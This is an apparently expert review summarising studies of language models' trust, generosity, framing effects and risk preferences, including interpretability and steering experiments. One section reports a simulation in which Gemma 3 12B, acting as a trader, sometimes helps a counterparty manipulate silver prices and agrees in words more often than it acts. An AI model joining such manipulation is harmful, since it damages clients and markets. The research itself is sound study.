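A track record can change whether a model prefers a human expert or an algorithm. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in each for 27 tasks. On a scale from 1 to 100, the models rated the experts 5 to 31 points higher on average. In the original human study, people preferred the expert in 77% of the tasks.

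The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from each source and asked them to bet an imaginary $100 on one source. In each trial, one source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the more accurate one in half of the trials. The models now chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when the predictions were about students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. Although this task involves a bet, the outcome depends on the accuracy of a prediction, so both tasks measure trust in an answer.

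This contradiction had mostly disappeared when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average ratings were close to neutral, and only GPT-5 showed a significant difference, in favour of the algorithm. The newer models also bet on the better predictor more often. Bo and colleagues point out that less biased models may be worse stand-ins for people, who have these biases, although public attitudes to algorithms may also have changed since the human studies.

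### Questionnaires and behaviour

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of trust between copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The researchers used investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000 to measure trust in goodwill. To measure something closer to trust in an answer, they had one copy try to change the other's view on disputed questions or on which of two politicians had done more good. The models also answered an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists designed for close human relationships.

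Before these tests, the researchers tried to build trust through a friendly three-exchange conversation, a prewritten conversation, or an instruction describing an existing relationship. GPT-4o and Gemini then reported much more faith in their partner, while DeepSeek's answers hardly changed. Investments rose mainly for Gemini, and DeepSeek invested less when the stakes were high. All three models became easier to persuade, even though the persuasive message was identical in every condition. Telling a model only that its partner was another AI had much less effect.

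Across the different ways of building trust, changes in questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with changes in behaviour. The methods that made models easiest to persuade also raised their investments least. These correlations compare methods rather than models, so they do not mean that a model that reports more trust generally invests less. The starting levels also limit how much a method can raise investment. With the smallest budget, models invested between 58% and 79% before any attempt to build trust, so the most generous could increase its investment by at most 21 percentage points.

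Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a different questionnaire. Training on documents about exploitative users lowered the model's reported trust in people, but the retrained copy sent more money to strangers than the original model did. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a trust game. This may also be true of people, since Bo and colleagues cite economic experiments in which stated attitudes did not predict behaviour.

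### Playing against itself

Unlike a person, a model can also be paired with a copy of itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica tested this with a public goods game of 20 rounds. Each player gets 10 points a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. The giver therefore loses 0.2 points on each point contributed, but if both give everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10. The game measures a mix of generosity and trust in the partner's goodwill.

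GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or, falsely, itself. It also told the model to pursue the common good or its own payoff, or gave it no objective. For games where both players had the same objective, the table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself than when told it was playing another AI agent.

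| | Common good | No objective | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

Models told to be selfish became more generous towards a supposed copy of themselves, and models told to pursue the common good became less generous. But the effect weakened when the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and no longer asked for reasoning. None of the differences then exceeded 0.7 points, and for Llama and Qwen the effect under the selfish objective changed direction.

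In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together. When told to pursue the common good, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it was also told that the others were copies. This was the opposite of its response in the first experiment. GPT-4o showed no significant difference under any objective. The larger group also changes the incentives, because each contributed point returns only 0.4 points to the giver.

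Models can cooperate with a partner because it is similar to them, without trusting its goodwill. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

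Some models treated the score as the probability, q, that the partner would make the same choice. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating then earns 3q on average, and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q). Cooperation pays at least as well if

3q ≥ 5 − 4q, so q ≥ 5/7, or about 71%.

A model that reasons this way can be entirely selfish, and the models' written reasoning mostly referred to maximising their own payoff. The calculation depends on the score predicting the partner's choice, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise.

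## Whether framing moves models as it moves people

Rewording a choice without changing its outcomes should not affect what people choose, but it often does. If models respond to wording in the same way, researchers could use them to study how wording affects decisions, but a model's advice would also depend on how a user phrased the question.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group of 155 chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die.

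| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 28% |
| "400 people will die" | 22% | 78% |

The two versions describe the same programmes, and every option saves 200 people on average. Changing the wording still moved 50% of the students from one option to the other. Doctors and university staff showed the same reversal.

Prospect theory predicts this reversal. Suppose that its typical exponent for money, 0.88, also applies to lives, and leave probabilities undistorted. The one-in-three chance of saving 600 people is then worth as much as saving

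600 × (1/3)^(1/0.88) ≈ 172

people for certain, so the sure 200 is better. The two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is as bad as

600 × (2/3)^(1/0.88) ≈ 378

certain deaths, so the gamble is better than a sure 400. Loss aversion plays no part here, because in the second version it multiplies both options by the same factor.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models this problem and three similar ones about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They presented each problem in both wordings, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table compares how often the models and the 1981 students chose the sure option.

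| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Students in 1981 | 72% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people, and their average shift of 56 points is close to the students' 50. But framing may usually affect people by less than 50 points. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found moderate framing effects in people. Chandramouli and Gernand tested 198 students and found a difference of only 19 points between framings when the students had read little or no extra information. That figure is rough, because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always answered the gain questions first.

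Extra information also reduced the effect in most of the models. When GPT-4.1 could read four cards with more details about the options, its gap fell from 62 points to 4, although GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. These reasons could have narrowed GPT-4.1's gap without making the model less sensitive to the wording, because it already took the sure option every time under the gain wording and could only choose it more often under the loss wording.

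### Described gambles and past outcomes

*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which found a divide between reasoning and conversational models, also tested how the presentation of a gamble affects each group. The researchers compared 20 models with 360 Americans on three pairs of gambles, which resembled classic ones without copying them. Some prompts described a gamble in words, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. Others showed 20 or 100 past payoffs. The researchers also varied the order of the two gambles, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether they asked the model for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical justification.

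The choices of reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. Neither group's choices were close to people's, though the conversational models came somewhat closer. The highest correlation with people for any leading model was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with the maximiser's, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from expected value.

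Changing the order of the gambles strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. People were closer to the reasoning models in this respect. They also appeared much less sensitive than conversational models to whether the payoffs were gains or losses, which seems to contradict the disease problem. The contradiction comes from the measure. If p_gain and p_loss are the shares choosing a particular option in the two versions, the researchers define consistency as

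1 − average of |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|.

A chooser is perfectly consistent under this formula if it always picks one option in the gain version and the other in the loss version. This makes sense if the loss version turns each win into an equal loss, since the better gamble then becomes the worse one. The disease problem is a different test because it describes the same outcomes in two ways. The students' answers to it, 72% and 22%, would score 1 − |0.72 − 0.78| = 0.94, so the formula would count a classic framing effect as almost perfect consistency. The reasoning models' high scores therefore don't show that they would be unaffected by the wording of the disease problem.

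Seeing histories of payoffs made every model choose less like the expected-value maximiser and more like people. The change was small for the leading reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People, however, chose more like the maximiser when they saw histories. The noise in short histories may explain part of the models' change. In the paper's example, $100 appears in 15 of 20 payoffs, which suggests a 75% chance instead of the true 70%. Such a sample could mislead even a model that calculated perfectly, and many models did choose more rationally when shown 100 payoffs.

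Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. The researchers didn't collect every type of explanation from people, so it is unclear whether explaining a choice affects people in the same way.

### Mathematical training as a cause

To find out what separates the two groups, the researchers compared open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version. They fitted a form of prospect theory that includes decisiveness, which measures how reliably a chooser picks the option it values more. A value of 0.01 means almost random choice, and 1,000 was the maximum. These are the results for gambles described in words:

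| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B, conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two conversational Qwen models seem to behave like people here, choosing consistently between gains and almost randomly between losses. However, the human figures pool everyone's answers. If half of the participants firmly preferred one loss and half firmly preferred the other, the pooled answers would look random even though no individual chose randomly.

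The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the split. The pairs support this, but reasoning models also tend to write out their working before they answer, so a model may choose by expected value because of what it learned in training or because it has just done the calculation. The researchers also examined Olmo at several stages of post-training. They found no systematic effect from the later stages and suspect that the two versions diverge in the first, when the model learns from example answers. Training one copy of a base model on mathematical reasoning and another on an equal amount of non-mathematical reasoning would better test whether mathematics matters.

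### A vote on survival

Wording had an even larger effect in a hypothetical life-or-death choice. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine that every living person must choose A or B. Everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless at least half of all people choose B. In one prompt, the researchers stated the rules from the individual's perspective, beginning with the fact that choosing A guarantees survival. In the other, they wrote that if most people choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if most choose B, everyone will survive.

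The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the first prompt and 68.8% of replies to the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. Claude models did the same whenever they named an option, though about a quarter of their replies named neither. DeepSeek's models changed least, from 25% to 35%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The two prompts describe the same outcomes, except that the second doesn't cover an exact tie. But they make different facts obvious. The second never states outright that A is safe, and it presents a majority for B as the way to save everyone, although everyone would also survive if they all chose A. Many models may have missed this. In an exploratory comparison, models chose B in 81% of replies to the second prompt without visible reasoning and 25% with it. For the first prompt, the figures were 5% and 0.3%, so the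 effect of the wording was about 76 points without reasoning and 25 with it. Wang and Zhang did not assign reasoning at random, so other differences between the models may partly explain why the effect was smaller with reasoning.

The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would react as strongly. Wang and Zhang also proposed that isolation makes models more sensitive to framing, but they didn't test models that could communicate.

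### Retelling the same facts

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied subtler changes in 24,070 moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They first recorded which of two options a model preferred, then tried to reverse that preference without changing the facts. Value framing retold the story to emphasise values that favoured the rejected option. Time framing emphasised the short term for the rejected option and the long term for the preferred one. Vivid framing described the rejected option in more concrete language.

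The main tests used three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the average share of their choices that changed, next to the share that changed after an ordinary paraphrase.

| | After framing | After a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 41% | 20% |
| Time | 30% | 20% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% |

These figures only make sense when compared with the paraphrases, which changed about a fifth of the models' choices in the first two comparisons without any deliberate framing. Vivid language made no more difference than a paraphrase.

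Part of the effect of value framing may also come from a change in the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone could consistently remove the first post and keep the second. A language model checked that the rewritten scenarios preserved the facts, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers. However, the study didn't test how the rewriting affected people's decisions.

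Hwang and colleagues then used the logit lens to compare cases in which framing changed the choice with cases in which it didn't. The two sets differed mainly from the middle to the final layers. They had to differ by the last layer, but they differed little before the middle layers, which is more informative. Time framing had the clearest internal effect, raising the scores of words such as "immediate" and "instantly". Value framing changed the most choices, but its internal effects were hard to interpret.

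Telling the models to be objective made their choices change more than half of the time. Random answers would change about half of the time, so this instruction may have made the models erratic rather than more sensitive to framing. Combining an instruction to rely on core values with changes to the residual stream worked better, reducing the overall share of changed choices from 29% to 13% in Llama, from 22% to 18% in Mistral, and from 32% to 21% in Qwen.

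### A trader under pressure

In a long task, a partner can repeat the same framing many times. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, in a simulation based on a lawsuit over silver price manipulation. The model traded silver for Deutsche Bank and received 58 messages from a UBS trader. Six of them asked for help pushing the price, often far enough to trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which buy or sell automatically at a set price.

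In the loss version, the first request included the warning "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." In the gain version, it included "If it drops, we both come out ahead." Two more versions also made the model personally responsible for the loss or the gain. Margolin ran ten simulations of each version and measured how often the model traded in the requested direction. For days with chat but no trading, Margolin later measured how often the model agreed in words.

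| | Traded as requested | Agreed in words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 20% |
| Loss | 25% | 80% |
| Loss with blame | 33% | 69% |
| Gain | 10% | 13% |
| Gain with credit | 18% | 28% |

On trading, the average for the two loss versions differs from the average for the two gain versions by 15 percentage points. This is a fairer estimate of the framing effect than the 20-point difference between the loss and neutral versions, because the neutral request gave no reason to comply.

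Nearly all of the effect came from the first two requests, which the model went along with 75% and 80% of the time under the loss versions, compared with 45% and 40% under the gain versions. It went along with the other four in 4 of 80 cases under the loss versions and never under the gain versions. Margolin estimates that the effect shrank by 6.3 points with each request. The requests always came in the same order, so the model may have become less sensitive to framing, or the later requests may have been harder to join. The model kept agreeing in words even after it had mostly stopped trading as requested.

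Framing the earlier conversation had a larger effect than framing the current request. At saved points in the simulations, framing only the current request raised the estimated probability of going along with the request from 18% to between 25% and 30%, while framing only the earlier conversation raised it to 41% on average.

Margolin also tried to recreate the effect inside the model, using a steering vector built from loss-framed and neutral requests. Margolin predicted that the vector would make the model more likely to go along with a request, but it lowered the probability by 6.4 points compared with random vectors. Next, Margolin extracted states from documents full of emotional phrases about loss, blame, gain or credit, and added them throughout simulations. With the loss and blame states, the model refused all 60 requests in words but still made the requested trade in two cases. With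 the gain and credit states, it made the requested trade in 19 of 60 cases, compared with 4 of 30 when Margolin added nothing (p = 0.051).

However, when Margolin added the same states at a single saved decision, all four made the model comply. It did so in 37 of 40 replies, compared with 1 of 10 without them. Over a whole simulation, the model also reads its own earlier replies, so a few early refusals may lead to more. The document states point in almost entirely different directions from the state that the UBS trader's loss-framed requests produce. These interventions show that a model's internal state can affect its decision, but they don't explain how the trader's words affected it.

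The effect may also be specific to Gemma. Ministral 3 14B, a small model from Mistral, traded as requested 27% of the time under neutral wording and 23% under loss wording, though each figure comes from only five simulations.

### Lotteries in four cities

Translating a question also changes its wording but not the payoffs. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, took lottery choices from surveys of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, then had each model choose as that person.

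They estimated risk aversion with the utility function

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r),

where x is the payoff. A person with an r of 0 is risk-neutral, and a higher r means more risk aversion.

| | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | – | 0.80 | – |
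| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

One lottery in Sydney offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, worth 10.25 on average. At the estimated values of r, its certainty equivalent is about 7.3 for people, 5.6 for o1-mini and 1.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was this risk-averse even though the prompt told it to compare the expected values. Song and colleagues describe both models as more risk-averse than people, but in the Hong Kong sample, by far the largest, o1-mini was less risk-averse than people.

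Answering in Chinese increased the error in all four comparisons, although most of the people in Hong Kong and Nanjing had taken the survey in Chinese. Three of the increases were fairly small. The largest was GPT-4o's in Nanjing, where the survey used Holt and Laury's list of ten choices. A person with the average estimated r there would switch to the riskier option when the chance of the higher payment reached 50%. GPT-4o would switch at 60% in English and 80% in Chinese.

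Song and colleagues suspect that the models learned too little from Chinese text. This could explain the larger errors, but Chinese did not make the models consistently more cautious, since o1-mini became bolder in Hong Kong. The surveys also didn't compare people's answers in the two languages, so they can't show whether language affects people and models in the same way.

### Effects that remain in newer models

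GPT-4o and o1-mini date from 2024, and several other models in these experiments are also old. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) included newer ones. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about important decisions in health, finance, careers and law, and stated the odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. Each model gave a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain.

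Describing an option by its chance of failure instead of its chance of success changed the models' recommendation in 32.4% of cases, but reversed it between yes and no in only 0.6%. In the most common change, the answer was uncertain when the chance of success was given and no when the chance of failure was given. People also tend to judge an option less favourably when its description emphasises failure, so the models shifted in the same direction as people. The study doesn't show whether the effect is the same size in people, because no people made the same decisions.

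When the odds were worded differently, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases, GPT-4.1-mini in 29% and GPT-5 in 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed theirs in about 23%. The effect is smaller in these newer models than in GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, but it persists, and GPT-5 was no steadier than GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the steadier group in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* but changed its advice in 33% of cases here, so a model can choose consistently between simple gambles and still change its advice when the odds are reworded. When Zhang and colleagues put the odds into a standard form before three of the models answered, changes fell from 34% to 7%.

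Models match people most closely in the direction that gain and loss framing shifts their choices, both in the disease problem and in advice. It is harder to tell whether the effect is the same size, because GPT-4o's shift of 41 points is close to that of students in 1981 but about twice that of students in 2026. Histories moved people and models in opposite directions relative to expected value. The clearest sign that framing effects are fading in models is that reasoning models now largely ignore the order of simple gambles, as people mostly did.

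Better calculation alone would not remove the framing effect in the disease problem. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so maximising expected value does not favour either one, and the wording could still determine which one a model chooses.

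## Whether trust and generosity can be located and changed inside a model

Wording, partners and training text can change how much a model gives or trusts. Most of the evidence for this comes from models' answers, which can't show whether a model that gives half is being generous or has a habit of answering "half". Several researchers have looked for generosity and trust in the residual stream and tried to increase or decrease them. They mostly used small open models from 2024 and 2025, because these methods need access to a model's internal numbers.

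### Steering one variable at a time

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play a dictator game as a man or woman aged 20 to 60. The model could give a stranger up to $20. Some prompts also let it take up to $20, and some said the two would meet afterwards. In 571 of 1,000 games, the model correctly calculated both players' final amounts. It gave $10 in 65% of these games and nothing in the rest.

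To find a direction for gender, Ma averages the stream at each layer over all games with a female persona and subtracts the average over games with a male one. Ages and other details vary at random, so they should largely cancel out. The resulting vector, v, may still overlap with the vector for another variable, such as age, u. Ma removes the part of v that points along u:

v′ = v − (v·u / u·u)u.

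For example, if v = (3, 1) and u = (0, 2), then v·u is 2, u·u is 4, and v′ = (3, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The actual vectors have 4,096 numbers instead of two.

Ma also builds a decision vector, d, which is the average stream when the model gives $10 minus the average when it gives nothing. The part of v′ that points along d is

p = (v′·d / d·d)d.

Ma then multiplied p by a number from −30 to +30, added the result to the stream at one layer, and had the model play again. Ma ran 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations of 61 multipliers and 31 layers, and estimated how much a female persona changed the odds of giving in each combination.

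Two features of this design weaken the test. First, p is always a multiple of d. If d = (1, 1), the example gives p = (1.5, 1.5), and age or any other variable would also give a multiple of (1, 1). Gender therefore determines only the strength and sign of the push, although Ma describes the intervention as specific to the chosen variable. Second, Ma appears to add the same push whether the persona is male or female. This should change how much both personas give but not the difference between them.

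A female persona had a statistically significant effect after 320 of the interventions (17%), and in 315 of these it made giving more likely. Whether Ma pushed towards "female" or away from it made little difference, since the correlation between the strength of the push and its effect was below 0.05. Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model.

A simpler explanation is that the pushes did almost nothing. In the baseline games, a female persona already raised the log-odds of giving by 0.21, but with too few games for this to be significant. Suppose the true figure is 0.18 and steering has no effect. About 17% of the experiments would then reach significance anyway, and about 99% of those effects would be positive. The number of usable games also varied about as much as chance predicts, with a standard deviation of 15.3 compared with an expected 15.4. (The average was 615,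 higher than the baseline's 571, so something may have differed between the baseline and the steered games.)

In Ma's measurements of where each variable matters, the vector for the "give" and "take" versions was almost parallel to the decision vector. This match may overstate how much the framing drives the choice, because it comes partly from how the decision vector was built. The model gave more often in the "give" version, so one of the two groups of games used to build the decision vector contained more "give" prompts than the other.

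### Features for generous and selfish prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer effect in the same model. They told it that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, with every other word the same, and asked it to divide $100. It gave 49.1% when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. With neither word it gave 46.4%, so most of the difference comes from the word "selfish".

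The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features per layer. They scored each feature by how far the difference between the two streams pointed in its direction. To avoid features tied to one wording, they kept only those that also scored strongly, with the same sign, in eight other versions with different sums and phrasings. The top 2,048 features were concentrated in the middle layers, peaking around layer 20 of 32.

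Next, they checked which of these features were active in other tasks. They classified 327 as more active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and 328 as more active in reasoning, such as school maths problems. The judgement features were more common in layers 13 to 20 and the reasoning features in layers 21 to 26.

To test what the features do, the researchers used activation patching. They gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the judgement features and 0.6 for an equally large random set of the unclassified ones. Giving differs by 27 points between the two prompts, so replacing the reasoning features alone removed more than a third of the difference.

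Some of these features may represent the answer more than a motive. Under the logit lens, one feature in layer 23 promoted the words "split" and "50", and one in layer 28 promoted "zero" and "0". Maths problems would pick out features that help the model write numbers. The eight other versions reduce this risk somewhat, because half of $20 or $128 isn't 50, but a feature for "half" or "zero" would still pass.

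Zhang and colleagues also found many more features linked to negative words, such as "sad" and "hate", than to positive ones. They suggest that the model's giving may be closer to avoiding guilt than to seeking satisfaction. But patching the features linked to emotion hardly changed how much the model gave, so their intervention provides little support for this interpretation.

### From the dictator game to other games

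The researchers then combined the differences in the judgement and reasoning features into a steering vector and applied it in other games, using prompts that contained neither "generous" nor "selfish". In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered it to 2.8%. Contributions to a public goods game and offers in an ultimatum game also rose when the vector was added and fell when it was subtracted. The vector therefore transferred to other games better than the cooperation vector described earlier, which pushed a similar model towards choosing the hare in the stag hunt.

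Before steering, this model gave 46% in the dictator game but sent only 16% in the trust game, where the receiver could repay it. People send more in the trust game than they give in the dictator game. Steering raised the amount the model sent in the trust game to near the human average of 50%, but gave it no new reason to expect repayment, so the change looks more like generosity than trust.

Generosity doesn't explain every result. In the ultimatum game, adding the vector also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as the responder, whereas a generous responder would accept less. A preference for equal splits could explain this, as could a general tendency to answer "half".

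Two other versions of the dictator game could help separate these explanations. In one, the recipient gets only 25 cents for each dollar given, so the model would have to give $80 of its $100 for both to end up with $20. In the other, the recipient gets $4 for each dollar given, so giving $20 leaves both with $80. A vector for equal outcomes should push the model towards giving $80 in the first version and $20 in the second. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the vector increased giving, which could mean that it made the model more generous or only that it made the model write larger numbers.

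They tested that possibility with three short maths puzzles, and the vector hardly changed the answers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and the model may give it such a high probability that a small push would not change it. A better check would be a task in which generosity calls for a small number, such as asking the model how much of the $100 it would keep.

### Altruism in words and in choices

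In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector from full written answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a co-worker. Qwen2.5 7B answered 50 dilemmas under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs whose answers clearly differed. The vector was the average difference in the residual stream between the two kinds of answer, and they added multiples of it at layer 20 of 28.

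The model played six games: the dictator, trust and ultimatum games, a prisoner's dilemma, a fishing game in which overfishing destroys a shared stock, and a game in which it could compensate someone for a $100 loss it had caused. In the dictator game, it normally gave $15 of $100. Adding three times the vector raised this to $55.

Subtracting the vector had a much weaker effect. It made the model slightly more selfish at first, but giving in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again when more than twice the vector was subtracted. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be selfish by default, or that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions instead of at opposite ends of one.

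The first explanation explains much of the difference, because a model that gives $15 can give at most $15 less. It also fits the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which started near an equal split and moved easily towards zero, but it can't explain why giving rose again under the strongest negative steering. Those answers were becoming less coherent, and a model that picks amounts almost at random would give more than $15 on average.

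The vector also changed how the model explained its choices. In the dictator game, the model used the word "utility" an average of 1.5 times per answer when three times the vector was subtracted. It almost never used the word when the same amount was added, and wrote about kindness instead. But its words often changed more than its choices. In the compensation game, altruism ratings tripled at the strongest setting, while the amount offered rose by only half.

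A second vector, for forgiveness, sometimes made the model's words more forgiving but its choices less so. In a trust game with a receiver who had returned nothing before, adding the vector made the model write more about rebuilding trust but send less money, typically about $30. It also made the model more willing to pay to punish an unfair partner. GPT-4.1 mini, which had helped select the examples for the vectors, still rated the answers as more forgiving, so anyone relying on its ratings alone would have concluded that the vector worked.

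Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of others. These changed its predictions of another player's generosity more than the vectors for its own behaviour did, so the model's expectations and its own behaviour seem to be at least partly separate. This separation would let researchers test trust better by adding the expectation vector while the model plays the sender in a trust game, and again in a dictator game where the gift is also tripled. If the vector increases trust, the model should send more in the trust game but not in the dictator game, where the recipient can't repay it.

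### Prompts compared with steering

In a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, compared prompts with steering as ways to change how much a model gives. They tested ten open models on a dictator game and fitted a formula for aversion to inequality. If the model offers a share p, the value of the outcome to the model is

(1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0).

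Here α measures dislike of having more than the other player, and β measures dislike of having less. When the offer is below an equal split, each extra percentage point offered lowers the model's share by 1 point and narrows the gap between the players by 2. Offering more is therefore worthwhile only if α is above 0.5.

The researchers report α as a logarithm. Converted back, it is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models, 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, and 0.42 for people. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so they could not estimate its α. Any α above 0.5 predicts an equal split, so the exact figures for the eight models mainly reflect how tightly their offers cluster around half. These figures make the models appear far more averse to inequality than people, but the human figure is an average, and many people give half.

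A single figure also doesn't show how much some models' offers depended on their role in the prompt. The table gives approximate offers from the researchers' regressions.

| | Advising a player | Playing, addressed as "you" | Playing as "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
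| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the offers in three ways. The first was masking, which keeps the payoffs but changes the story. In one version, a currency trader decides what discount to offer a bank, knowing the currency can be sold at full price if the bank refuses. Offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero, and other models' offers also became more self-interested. The researchers think masking works partly because the models no longer recognise a famous game. But giving a bank a discount is different from giving a person money, so people who give half in a dictator game might also refuse to give the bank a discount.

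Personas had much less effect. The researchers tested 60 personas, each a detailed description of a fictional American, and collected about 25,000 replies from each of seven models. Differences between personas explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any other model's.

For the third method, steering, they built vectors by contrasting prompts for a "rationally optimizing agent" with prompts for a "fair and equitable agent", all set in the currency story. The vectors had only slight effects in that story but considerable effects in the ordinary dictator game, where pushing towards self-interest moved offers towards zero and pushing the other way moved them towards an even split. Even Gemma 3 began to share, though only at extreme strengths. Steering therefore gave finer control than masking and worked on more models than personas did. It was less reliable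 in a job-search task, where it changed Phi 4's apparent patience but not Gemma 3's.

### Recognising trustworthy text

All of these interventions target what a model gives or expects. A model might also carry information about whether someone seems trustworthy. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) looked for this information in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using 1,400 personal accounts of purchases that readers had rated for trustworthiness. For each attention head, they trained a probe to distinguish accounts rated high from those rated low.

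Heads that responded differently to the two groups appeared throughout Llama, from the middle layers onwards in Mistral, and mostly in Qwen's last layers. The best probe was right 66.5% of the time in Llama, 66.9% in Mistral and 61.8% in Qwen. Picking the best of many probes inflates these figures. Llama has 1,024 heads, and the researchers tested each probe on about 280 accounts. If the two groups were equally large and every probe were guessing, the best would still be right about 60% of the time. Probes of the residual stream give better evidence, because they worked best between about layers 18 and 24 in all three models.

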